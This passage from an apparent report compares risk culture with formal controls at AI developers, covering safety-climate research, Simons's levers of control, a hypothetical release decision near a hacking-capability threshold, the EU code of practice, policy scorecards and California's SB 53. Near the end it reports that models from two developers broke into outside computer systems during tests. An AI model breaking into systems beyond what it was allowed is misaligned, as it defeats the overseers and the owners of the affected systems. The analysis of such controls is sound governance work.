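| Importance of safety in the last conversation (1 to 3) | 1.84 | 2.78 | 1.68 | 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in the last conversation (1 to 3) | 2.27 | 1.41 | 2.38 | 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.93 | 3.19 | 3.29 |
| Workers' account of their own safety behaviour (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 2.93 |
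| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 | 7.79 | 6.23 | 6.09 |

For the two rows on conversations, "before" and "after" mean the first and second rounds of telephone calls.

The audit scores are the most convincing evidence. The climate questionnaire asked workers about the same supervisors whose talk had changed, so a better score was likely. The two auditors came from outside the company, did not know which teams had received feedback, and looked at hazards such as unsafe handling of materials. The change in how supervisors talked had apparently affected the condition of the workplace.

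The trial has limits. One supervisor refused to take part, so the researchers moved his team to the control group and replaced it with another team. The paper reports average scores below 1 for talk about teamwork on a scale that starts at 1, which looks like an error. Zohar and Polachek did not count injuries, and they took their final measurements no more than eight weeks after the feedback period. They had planned to return a year later, but the company changed hands.

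The experiment also did not separate the effect of what supervisors said from the effect of what they did. A supervisor who has just decided to talk more about safety may also order better gloves or stop a job that looks dangerous. The feedback also led supervisors to talk less about speed. It might have had much less effect if they had added a safety reminder to every conversation but pressed for output as hard as before.

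### Why staff may follow their immediate manager

Staff have good reasons to pay more attention to their immediate manager than to the chief executive. The manager assigns their work, notices shortcuts and writes their annual reviews. When safety and the schedule conflict, as they often do on a late project, the manager has to choose between them, even if the chief executive says that both matter. Zohar and Polachek argue that employees learn the real priorities mainly from those conflicts.

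Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that an organisation's safety climate tended to match that of its groups, but affected workers' safety behaviour only through the climate of their own group. Groups in the same organisation still differed, which Zohar and Luria attribute to supervisors' discretion. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory safety practices* reports that supervisors who habitually gave priority to safety had groups with better safety climates. The simplicity and consistency of those habits predicted how much the group agreed about the climate.

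The chief executive of the engineer's company has said that anyone may stop a launch. But if the engineer's manager sighs at every delay and asks when the tests will be finished, she will learn to finish the tests rather than delay the launch, even if she never doubts that the chief executive was sincere. Her manager may also believe in the policy but hear only about deadlines from his own boss.

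An intervention that covers the whole workforce can still depend on supervisors. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) covered 520 health-care employees in five organisations. Those who took part in a safety programme reported a better safety climate and safer behaviour than a control group. Among participants, scores were higher for those who thought their supervisor supported the programme. Supervisors may have made the programme work, or employees who liked it may also have taken a kinder view of their supervisors.

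Executives below the top also appear to influence larger decisions. When Bertrand and Schoar looked at acquisitions, much of the extra variation they could explain came from executives other than chief executives and finance chiefs, mainly division heads and chief operating officers. Wells Fargo's regional managers likewise influenced how hard their branches had to sell.

But senior managers influence what middle managers do. The refinery supervisors kept improving after the feedback stopped, and Zohar and Luria suggest that this was because senior managers had changed what they expected of supervisors. A chief executive who wants tests reported may achieve more by asking division heads how many launches they postponed than by writing to all staff.

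### What a board can infer

A board learns little from hearing a chief executive say that she cares about risk, because careless leaders say it too. Suppose half the candidates for the job are careful, and that 95% of the careful ones and 85% of the careless ones say at interview that they care about risk. A candidate who says so has a 53% chance of being careful (0.95 ÷ 1.80), up from 50% before the interview.

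The board learns much more from what a candidate has given up for the sake of caution. Suppose 40% of careful candidates have postponed a profitable launch because of an unresolved doubt, but only 5% of careless ones have. If the two types are equally common, a candidate who has done this has an 89% chance of being careful (0.40 ÷ 0.45). The figures are invented, but they show why directors should ask about such sacrifices. They should also ask who made the decision, because the candidate's previous board may have insisted on the delay.

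Bernile and colleagues suggest that boards also consider candidates' early-life experiences. This seems a poor way to judge an individual. The difference between groups of chief executives is only an average, and plenty of those who lived through terrible disasters are still bold. Directors can learn more from a candidate's past decisions than from the disasters she experienced as a child.

It may be more useful to ask what a candidate understands well. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos theorise that managers in complex environments allocate their scarce attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise. A chief executive with a background in sales might then follow every customer complaint closely but only skim the test reports, which would increase the company's risk even if she had no particular taste for it.

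The board should also look at whom the chief executive appoints. If she promotes a manager who delayed a launch to investigate a failed test, staff learn that caution need not end a career. If she moves that manager to a minor post, they learn the opposite, whatever she tells them. Appointments to middle management deserve particular attention because staff see how those managers react every day.

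Directors can check whether the message reaches staff. Zohar and Polachek had students conduct the telephone interviews, which took three to five minutes each, and gave about an hour's training to the people who explained the results to supervisors. A board could commission similar interviews, asking a random selection of engineers what their manager last treated as important. If the answers are all about deadlines, the directors should be sceptical of the chief executive's account of the culture.

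### When the leader can overrule the controls

A leader's judgement matters far more if she can overrule the people who are supposed to check it. Suppose a chief executive mistakenly approves 10% of dangerous launches, and an independent safety officer with a veto misses a fifth of those. Then 2% of dangerous launches would go ahead. If the chief executive can overrule the veto whenever she is convinced that a launch is safe, the figure could return to 10%, because she would be just as convinced when she was wrong.

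A strong culture may not compensate for the loss of the veto if it depends on the same person. The engineer can report the failed run, and her manager can pass it on, but the report ends up with someone who has already made up her mind. After a few such cases, staff may stop reporting odd results because they expect nothing to happen. The company would then have lost both the veto and the information the safety officer needed to use it.

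The leader need not be reckless. Carrie Tolstedt believed in the sales model she protected at Wells Fargo. Bertrand and Schoar describe one version of economic theory in which managers can impose their own preferences where control over them is weak. A leader's power to overrule others weakens that control exactly when the leader's preferences differ from everyone else's.

A board may still want the chief executive to have the power to override safety officers, since they also make mistakes and some decisions cannot wait. But the directors need to hear about every override from someone whose pay and job she does not control, and soon enough to stop the launch.

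## How can shared beliefs be combined with formal controls?

A company can combine shared beliefs with formal controls by using each where the other is weak. Shared beliefs help people deal with situations that the rules don't cover, while formal limits hold even when people have convinced themselves that a risk is worth taking. Robert Simons, an accounting scholar at Harvard, devised the best-known scheme for this, the levers of control. Surveys show that companies tend to use his four levers together, but the evidence that the levers strengthen one another is weak.

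### The four levers

Simons (1995), in *Control in an Age of Empowerment*, wanted to know how managers could encourage initiative without letting employees ruin the firm. At the investment bank Kidder, Peabody, a trader had allegedly booked fictitious profits, and the bank lost $350 million. Simons thought that most managers understood control too narrowly, as checking results against a plan. He called this the diagnostic lever and added three others. Each lever answers something he believed people want from work:

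| Lever | What people want | What gets in the way | What managers provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief systems | To contribute | Uncertainty about the purpose of the work | Core values and a mission |
| Boundary systems | To do right | Pressure or temptation | Rules, with penalties for breaking them |
| Diagnostic controls | To achieve | Lack of focus or resources | Clear targets, and support in meeting them |
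| Interactive controls | To create | Lack of opportunity, or fear of risk | Open discussion of what the company does not know |

**Diagnostic controls** compare results with targets, so managers can step in only when a number looks wrong. When these are the only controls, they tempt people to manipulate the numbers. The retailer Nordstrom tracked its staff's sales per hour, and some employees claimed that supervisors pressed them to under-report their hours. Settling those claims cost more than $15 million. Simons also followed ten new chief executives, many of whom set demanding goals soon after they arrived. Several division managers responded with false accounting entries, and one retail company then based its stock and price decisions on the false figures.

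**Belief systems** are the statements and routines leaders use to tell staff what the company is for. Managers at Johnson & Johnson regularly went over the company's credo with subordinates, and Simons thinks it guided them during the Tylenol crisis. Such statements are broad enough to suit everyone, so they rarely settle a particular case. They also depend on what leaders do. According to *Levers of control*, a guide from the professional accountancy body ICAEW, one bad decision can destroy a belief system that took years to build.

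**Boundary systems** set out what people must not do. Simons argues that a ban leaves more room for initiative than a procedure does, because people may still do anything the ban doesn't cover. Large consultancies, for example, forbid their staff to reveal clients' names even to their spouses. Some boundaries concern strategy rather than ethics, such as a computer company's list of markets to stay out of. A boundary doesn't cover problems that nobody foresaw when writing it, and companies often write one only after a scandal. General Electric banned improper cost allocation on government contracts after it had to suspend its $4.5 billion business with the US government in 1985.

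**Interactive controls** are information systems that senior managers use to take a regular, personal part in their subordinates' decisions. At a hospital supply company, senior managers met for several days each month to argue about a dozen new technologies that might make its products obsolete. Costs mattered too, but the company understood them well enough to leave them to diagnostic controls. The main drawback of interactive controls is that they take up so much of managers' time. Bedford (2015), in *Management control systems across different modes of innovation*, adds that people stop taking a target seriously if their managers constantly debate the assumptions behind it.

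Simons thought the levers were useful because they have opposing effects. Beliefs encourage people to look for opportunities, and boundaries stop them from pursuing some of the ones they find. His fullest example is an international construction company whose managers made multimillion-dollar decisions far from head office. The company used a credo to promote integrity and encourage them to be the best. It also banned work in countries where it would have to pay bribes, and kept a "turkey list" of project types that had lost money. A manager with only the credo might have taken on a prestigious sewage plant that the company knew from experience would lose money. The company's budgets and profit plans needed little attention from top managers, and it used one system, for project management, as the basis for regular face-to-face discussion.

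Simons did not recommend this mixture for every kind of work. He thought the older method, in which managers prescribe each task and watch people do it, was still effective where safety is essential, such as in nuclear power plants. A company that makes something dangerous may therefore need to give its researchers freedom but set strict procedures for the steps that could hurt people.

### Where the three lines of defence fit

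The three lines of defence cover two of the four levers well. The risk department sets limits, which are boundaries, and monitors whether the business stays within them, which is diagnostic control. Auditors check that both work, but none of the three lines is responsible for giving people a reason to care about risk.

Interactive control is also largely missing, although the second line's duty to challenge the business looks similar. A risk officer who asks a trader to explain a breach is comparing a result with a limit. Under interactive control, the chief executive would regularly meet with the trader and the risk officer to ask what could go wrong that no limit covers. Such meetings might have shown Credit Suisse's senior managers how exposed the bank was to Archegos.

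Senior managers write the credo, draw the boundaries, set the targets and chair the discussions, so the four levers provide no independent check on them. Simons mentions independent oversight and the separation of duties only as basic internal controls, which he says companies often sacrificed when they cut middle management. Martin, in *Simons' Levers of Control in Relation to the Balanced Scorecard*, summarises a later version that counts internal control as a fifth lever. The three lines supply much of this internal control.

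Simons's belief systems consist of documents and meetings, so they are formal controls like the other three levers and should not be equated with culture. Knowles (2023), in *Enhancement of Simons Levers of Control framework*, notes that the framework leaves out informal controls, such as the pressure colleagues put on each other. The engineer's team learned without any credo to treat a test that fails once as a faulty test, and a new credo might not change their minds.

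### Do the levers strengthen one another?

Two controls are complements if each does more good when the other is present, and substitutes if each does less. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous products, a formal limit alone would stop 30 and strong beliefs alone would stop 20. If a company with both stops 70, the controls are complements, because 70 is more than 30 + 20. If it stops only 35, they are substitutes, and the company could drop one without losing much.

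Widener (2007), in *An empirical analysis of the levers of control framework*, used a survey to study all four levers at once and found that they depended on one another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Research Note on the Levers of Control Framework in Management Accounting*, repeated the study outside the United States, and most of their results agreed with hers. *Taking Stock of Research on the Levers of Control with Meta-Analytic Methods* (2023) combined 58 samples (10,374 observations) and found that organisations use the levers together.

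These studies are good evidence that organisations tend to use the levers together, but not that the levers make each other more effective.

In *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes*, Sihag and Rijsdijk (2018) used data from 120 samples to compare three types of control, which differ from Simons's categories. These were outcome control (targets), behaviour control (procedures) and clan control, which means building shared values through social contact, selection and training. Clan control had the strongest correlation with performance, at 0.32, compared with 0.26 for behaviour control and 0.24 for outcome control. The gap widened when they estimated the three effects together, with clan control at 0.23 and the other two at 0.10 each.

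This is encouraging evidence for culture, but performance here meant things like profit, punctuality and customer satisfaction. A company can do well on all of these while running a small risk of disaster. The performance figures were also self-reported in 53 of the 58 samples on clan control.

Sihag and Rijsdijk conclude that the three controls are complements, but their test was too easy to pass. They had few earlier studies that measured how the effect of one control changes when another is present, so they took each control's own effect and added the effects of the other two, weighted by their correlations with that control. For targets, this gives 0.10 + (0.53 × 0.10) + (0.37 × 0.22), or about 0.23. Because 0.23 is more than 0.10, they count targets as a complement to the other controls. Any set of useful controls that tend to occur in the same companies would pass this test, even if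 none made the others more effective.

One of their smaller results fits Simons better. After allowing for the other controls, they found that heavier use of targets was associated with worse coordination and information flow inside the organisation (−0.15). This result comes from only six samples, but Simons would expect it when nothing else balances the targets.

Bedford's survey of top managers in 400 firms is a more direct test, and its results are mixed. In firms that concentrated either on refining what they already did or on searching for something new, individual levers were associated with better performance but did not strengthen each other. The effects of diagnostic and interactive controls depended on each other only in firms that tried to do both at once. An AI developer that sells one model while it researches the next is probably in this last group, so it has more reason than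 most firms to want both levers.

*Levers of Control and Managerial Performance*, a small Indonesian survey, makes the strongest claim for beliefs. It found that managers could perform well without a suitable mix of the other three levers as long as belief systems were strong. This conclusion rests on not finding an effect, which a small survey can easily miss, and it concerns managers' performance rather than how much risk they take.

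Nearly all this research has the same weaknesses as the surveys of risk culture in banks, since one manager typically describes both the controls and the results, usually at a single point in time. Johansson (2018), in *Testing for control system interdependence with structural equation modeling*, used data from 120 Swedish business units to compare two ways of testing for interdependence. Researchers who study the levers usually model one lever as influencing another. The alternative tests only whether units that use one lever more than expected also use another more than expected. This weaker claim suits data that cannot show which lever influences the other.

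Loose definitions are a more basic problem. Tessier and Otley (2012), in *A Conceptual Development of Simons' Levers of Control Framework*, argue that ill-defined concepts produce mixed results and make it hard for researchers to build on each other's work. They analyse ambiguities in Simons's levers to repair the framework. *Simons' Levers of Control Framework* (2017) found that researchers were still measuring the levers inconsistently. The 2023 meta-analysis supports this criticism, because its results depended partly on how researchers had defined diagnostic control.

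Part of the difficulty is that *Levers of Control* (Simons, 1994) distinguishes the levers by how managers pay attention to them as well as by their technical features. The same profit plan is diagnostic if the chief executive reads it once a quarter to check for shortfalls, and interactive if she argues about it with her staff every week. A researcher cannot tell the two uses apart by asking whether a company has a profit plan.

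### Similar risk departments, used differently

Anette Mikes, who studies risk management, avoided some of these problems by doing fieldwork inside banks. In *Risk management and calculative cultures* (2009), she compared two large banks that had both adopted company-wide risk management. At one, managers were "quantitative enthusiasts" who trusted risk models and used their output to measure and steer the business. At the other, "quantitative sceptics" treated the numbers as rough signals and relied more on the judgement of experienced people about what might go wrong. In *From counting risk to making risk count* (2011), she drew on interviews at other banks and found both attitudes among them too.

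In Simons's terms, the enthusiasts leaned towards diagnostic control and the sceptics towards interactive control, a difference that an organisation chart would not have shown. Mikes's studies therefore suggest that managers' beliefs about measurement influence which kind of control a risk department provides. The studies cannot show which attitude loses less money, because they cover only a few banks, which differ in too many other ways. Either attitude can be dangerous, since enthusiasts may ignore risks that their models leave out and sceptics can explain away any number they dislike.

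### A model just below the threshold

An AI developer's release decision shows how the levers might work together. Imagine that the company tests whether its new model can break into computer networks. The test has 100 tasks, and the company forbids release without extra safeguards if the model completes 50 or more. The model completes 47, a week before the launch. (Several real developers publish policies with thresholds for dangerous capabilities.)

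The model's true success rate may still be at or above the 50% threshold. With 100 tasks, luck typically moves a score by about 5 points in either direction. If the company knew nothing else about the model, there would be roughly a one in four chance that its true rate was that high.

The company uses all four levers:

- **Beliefs:** Leaders have said that they would rather lose a launch than help criminals attack a hospital, and last year they postponed a launch for that reason.
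- **Boundary:** The limit is 50 tasks. Staff may add a tougher test, but they may not repeat a test in the hope of a lower score. Only a committee of outside directors can grant an exception.
- **Diagnostic controls:** A weekly report compares each model's score with the limit, and each team's progress with the launch date.
- **Interactive controls:** Every week the chief executive meets the people who run the tests and asks what the results might have missed.

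The boundary permits release at a score of 47. But at the weekly meeting, a tester mentions that in eight of the 53 failed tasks, the model ran out of time while it was making progress. A real attacker would have no time limit. If the model could finish half of those tasks, it would score 51. The chief executive orders a test with more time, and the model scores 52. Engineers then add safeguards, which delays the launch by three weeks.

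Without the interactive lever, the weekly report shows 47 against a limit of 50, so the chief executive has no reason to look further and does not learn about the eight unfinished tasks in the log. The company releases the model without breaking any rule or acting against its beliefs. A tester with strong convictions might write to the chief executive unprompted, but she would have to realise that the time limit matters and believe that someone senior wanted to know.

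If the belief lever is missing instead, the meeting still takes place, but staff have noticed that people who delay launches get poor reviews. When the chief executive asks about the test, the tester truthfully replies that it ran as specified. A persistent chief executive could still find the problem by going through the failures one by one, but her questions can make up for weak beliefs only on the points she thinks to raise.

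If the company has no diagnostic controls, it has no score for how well the model can break into networks. It may still forbid the release of a model that is too good at this, but nobody knows whether this one is. One engineer found the model unimpressive, while another saw it do something alarming. Both want to avoid harm, so their shared beliefs do not settle the disagreement, and the more senior engineer will probably prevail.

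Without the boundary, the meeting still uncovers the unfinished tasks and the tougher test still gives 52, but the company now has to decide whether 52 is too high. The head of product points out that nothing special happens at 50, that a rival already sells a similar model, and that the model will help defenders as well as attackers. All three points may be correct. The company launches the model without the safeguards. The next model scores 56, and people compare it with the last one, which scored 52 and caused no known trouble.

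Without the boundary, staff can also repeat a test until they like the result. If a model's true success rate is 52%, a single run has about a 31% chance of scoring below 50%, and three independent runs have about a 67% chance of producing at least one such score. A team can do this in good faith, because a second run seems reasonable if they think the first was unlucky.

### Which levers can replace one another

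Shared beliefs and interactive controls can partly replace each other, because both bring out information that no rule requires anyone to report. A leader who keeps asking questions can learn things from indifferent staff, and committed staff can sometimes get information to a leader without being asked. ICAEW suggests that a strong belief system can also offset the worst effects of overused diagnostic controls, such as targets, though this failed badly at Wells Fargo, where the beliefs existed only on paper.

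Diagnostic controls replace none of the others, but a numerical boundary is useless without them.

Culture has no equivalent of a hard boundary, which matters most when everyone with influence is convinced that a particular release is safe. Shared beliefs work by convincing people, so they offer no protection when everyone sincerely makes the same mistake. Debate offers little protection either, since the most persuasive person may be wrong.

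Cultures can set hard limits through taboos. Most pilots would refuse to fly drunk even if no regulation forbade it, because they can recognise drunkenness and find the idea of flying drunk repellent. A numerical threshold does not provoke that reaction, since nobody finds 50 completed tasks much more alarming than 49. Such a threshold protects people only if somebody writes it down before the result arrives and the people who want to launch cannot move it afterwards.

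The boundary still has to be combined with the other levers, because it did not apply to the score of 47 and will sometimes delay a harmless model. The limit of 50 may also be wrong, and the company is more likely to discover this through the weekly discussions than through the limit itself.

The limit also fails if the chief executive can change it, so the developer in this example left decisions about exceptions to outside directors. The developer could also require that any change to the limit take effect only after 90 days and never apply to a model that staff have already tested.

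## What do rules and company policies ask of risk culture at AI developers?

Rules for AI developers treat risk culture as an addition to structure, and they define the structure much more precisely. The EU's code of practice sets out which roles a company should create, then calls for it to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives examples of the signs. California law protects employees who report dangers, which is one ingredient of such a culture. Most companies' safety policies contain little about culture, and much of what they contain is hard to check.

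### Roles and culture in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks", such as helping people to build biological weapons or escaping human control. Companies can show that they meet those duties by signing and following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025). In Commitment 8, signatories promise to define responsibilities for these risks (Measure 8.1), to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power (8.2) and to promote a healthy risk culture (8.3).

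The responsibilities in Measure 8.1 follow the three lines of defence closely, with the board above them:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Equivalent in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | First line |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second line |
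| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help where appropriate | Third line |

The chief risk officer must be independent of the business, but Measure 8.1 does not mention a veto. A company could comply even if its risk officer can only assess risks and advise.

Under Measure 8.3, companies must also take appropriate steps to ensure that the people with these responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. The measure lists seven indicators of a healthy culture:

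- Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
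- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The first three resemble the Financial Stability Board's indicators of tone, challenge and incentives. Its fourth indicator, accountability, corresponds roughly to Measure 8.1.

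### A presumption and a list of examples

A company that makes all four arrangements in Measure 8.1, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met the measure. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, would need a reason to conclude otherwise. Measure 8.3 contains no such presumption, so a company could display all seven indicators and still fall short. The indicators are only examples, so a company that lacks one is not automatically in breach.

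In theory this makes culture the more demanding requirement, since a company can never be sure it has done enough, but in practice it will probably be easier to neglect. The AI Office can see from an organisation chart that a company has no independent risk officer. To show that a company has failed to promote a healthy culture, the AI Office would need something closer to a Dutch examination of a bank's board, and the company could dispute the result.

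The indicators are also ambiguous. If nobody at a developer used the internal reporting channel last year, there may have been nothing to report, or people may have been afraid to report it. An anonymous survey could help to show which, but employees who own shares in the company have a reason to answer favourably, and such surveys only weakly predict even ordinary workplace injuries.

The AI Office could learn more by tracing a few real concerns, as DNB does with board decisions. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, so some of the records it would need should exist.

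Measure 8.3 also depends on Measure 8.1 for its scope, because the duty to ensure a reasoned and balanced approach applies only to people with assigned responsibilities. It would not cover an engineer without such responsibilities who sees a failed test shortly before a launch, although the indicators on surveys and reporting channels refer to staff in general.

Protection against retaliation is not entirely optional, even though it appears in a list of examples, because EU whistleblower law separately protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

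### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies as full signatories in September 2026, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains Commitment 8. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Companies that do not sign can still sell their models in the EU, but they must demonstrate compliance in another way.

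The Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models only since August 2026. A month later, its page on the code listed no action under Measure 8.1 or 8.3, and it is too early to know how strictly the AI Office will interpret either measure.

A company that wants to comply can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy by a non-profit that tests AI models. It has headings for promoting a healthy risk culture, responsibilities, resources and responses to serious incidents. METR marks which passages come from the Code's requirements for the contents of a framework, and does not include processes for Measures 7 to 10 among them. This suggests that a signatory has to promote a healthy risk culture but need not describe in its framework how it will do so.

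METR also warns that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. Because the sample is in the public domain, any developer could copy a respectable paragraph about culture from it in a few minutes, which makes it harder to judge developers by their policies.

### How SaferAI scored twelve company policies

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, for a framework that did not mention it, to 100%. One researcher gave the first scores for governance, and two others checked all the scores for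 consistency.

The median total score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The researchers deliberately set an aspirational standard, since they took it from industries where risk management has a longer history than it does in AI.

Three of the criteria concern culture. The table shows them beside two structural criteria: whether the company has an executive risk officer and whether internal auditors are involved in AI governance.

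| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up | Executive risk officer | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 90% | 25% | 25% |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 10% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
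| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Median | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Stelling and colleagues scored only the companies' written frameworks, so a company with excellent habits and a short policy would score badly. Amazon and Meta, for instance, surely have internal auditors, but their frameworks describe no role for them in AI risk. Stelling and colleagues also checked whether a framework describes a process, but didn't judge whether the process is good.

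The researchers read version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. As evidence of its tone, they quoted its description of the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with one that removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that shared the top score for speak-up.

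All twelve companies scored something for tone, but eight scored nothing for a risk officer. Only Anthropic scored high for a risk officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to train or deploy models and oversees the policy. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first or second line of defence. The distinction matters because someone who approves a launch cannot easily challenge it independently.

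Some statements about culture are much more specific than others. NVIDIA earned its 75% for risk culture with plans for regular safety drills and interviews in which engineers describe early warning signs. Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of its policy anonymously, with a route to the board for reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. An outsider with enough access could check whether Anthropic kept these promises.

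SaferAI gives culture little weight in its ratings of companies' risk management. The three culture criteria make up 10% of the governance score, and governance is a quarter of the total, so culture contributes 2.5% of a company's overall score. Internal audit alone contributes the same amount, if the audit category as a whole has the 20% of the governance score that the other categories leave.

### Why xAI did well on one list and failed on another

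xAI scored as high as Anthropic on tone. The evidence included its statement that it "seriously considers safety and security" while developing models. For risk culture, it received credit for saying that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI. Neither statement commits xAI to much. Its score for speak-up rests on something firmer, a commitment to protect whistleblowers who report breaches of its policy.

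The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published that summer, gave a very different impression. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven experts graded them. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI received an F both overall and for governance and accountability. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and wrote that its framework lacked "a defined decision-making authority" or any advisory, audit or oversight body.

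Five companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | SaferAI: average of the three culture scores | Future of Life Institute: governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | B |
| xAI | 58% | F |
| OpenAI | 20% | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− |
| Meta | 3% | D+ |

The two assessments rank the companies in the same order if xAI is left out. This is weak evidence that companies' documents are a guide to their conduct, because two rankings of four companies would match by chance one time in 24. The assessments also cover different things, since the institute's governance grade includes a company's legal structure and its record with whistleblowers.

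xAI's F may partly reflect its failure to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, for the first time since the index began, which left the panel with only public evidence about the company. The institute concedes that its focus on practices it can document "may undervalue" safety culture. Neither the institute nor SaferAI knows how an engineer at xAI would react to an odd test result.

A score based on text mostly measures what Schein would call espoused values, and how precisely the company has expressed them. Its conduct can be very different, as Meta's case shows. SaferAI gave Meta zero for speaking up because its framework did not cover the subject. The Future of Life Institute saw more of Meta's whistleblowing policies and thought their quality reasonable, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. An employee deciding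 whether to report a problem will learn more from that enforcement than from the policy.

Written commitments are still useful if outsiders can hold a company to them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. A company that promises an anonymous reporting channel and does not provide one has plainly broken its commitment, but it would be hard to prove that xAI had not *seriously considered* safety. The fines may therefore encourage companies to write about culture in vague terms. Text-based scores should penalise this vagueness more heavily than SaferAI's criterion for tone seems to.

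### What California requires for whistleblowers

SB 53 legally protects some employees who speak up about risk, but it does not require a healthy risk culture. Developers of frontier models may not retaliate against certain employees who report a reasonable belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company who can investigate, and the developer may not use contracts to prevent such reports.

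Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month on the investigation and the company's response. They must also share reports and responses with directors and officers at least once a quarter, but need not show a report to a director or officer accused in it.

The monthly updates address a weakness that the Future of Life Institute found in companies' own policies. Several policies offered good ways to submit a report, but even the leading companies scored at or near zero on matters such as standards for investigating reports. The quarterly reports to directors might have helped at Wells Fargo, where the head of the branch division controlled what the board heard about dismissals.

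SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other Californian law protects employees more generally when they report illegal conduct, but an engineer on an ordinary product team who reports something dangerous that breaks no law may not be protected. The act also helps only people who already think there is a danger, so the engineer's team would not use the act's reporting channel for a failed run that nobody there considers dangerous.

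Illinois has gone further on structural checks. The Future of Life Institute cites the independent audit requirements in the state's SB 315 as one of the new ways to hold developers accountable.

### Culture as evidence in a safety case

Some researchers would give assessments of culture a more formal role. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues propose that developers of high-risk AI should have to present a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator. Most of the evidence they discuss is technical, such as how a model behaves, what happens inside it and how the company trained it. They also include evidence about the organisation, such as its information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to emergencies.

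Evidence about culture could help a regulator assess a developer's report. A developer might report that its model failed 53 of 100 hacking tasks, and the regulator would want to know whether anyone doubted that figure. If staff regularly raise such doubts and managers act on them, the regulator has more reason to trust that the report is complete. But culture cannot show that the model is safe, because candid and careful people can still run the wrong test.

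If a model's release depended on the developer's risk culture, that culture would also be harder to measure by survey, because unfavourable answers could delay the launch. A regulator could send its own examiners instead, but they would need to understand both the tests and the organisation.

Companies are far from this. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for the safety of more advanced models, but Stelling and colleagues found no plan for doing so.

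Even under the affirmative safety proposal, a good culture would be only one of several pieces of evidence. Nothing in Measure 8.3 allows a company to do without an independent risk officer because its staff surveys are positive and its reporting channels are well used. A company that appoints the officer but neglects its culture breaks the same commitment, though the AI Office would find this much harder to prove.

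## Can staff belief in AI risk substitute for formal safety controls?

Staff belief in AI risk has not made up for missing safety controls, even at companies where many employees hold it. People at OpenAI and Anthropic have noticed odd behaviour in models, warned their managers and called for a slower pace. But in 2026 models from both companies broke into outside computer systems during tests because controls were missing or wrongly set up. Both companies responded mainly by adding formal controls.

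### Why belief might work

An engineer who thinks her product could kill millions of people, herself included, has a personal motive to look for danger, which no rule can give her. In this she is more like a pilot, who could die in a crash, than a bond trader. She is also harder to replace than most employees, so her managers have to take it seriously if she refuses to do work she considers unsafe.

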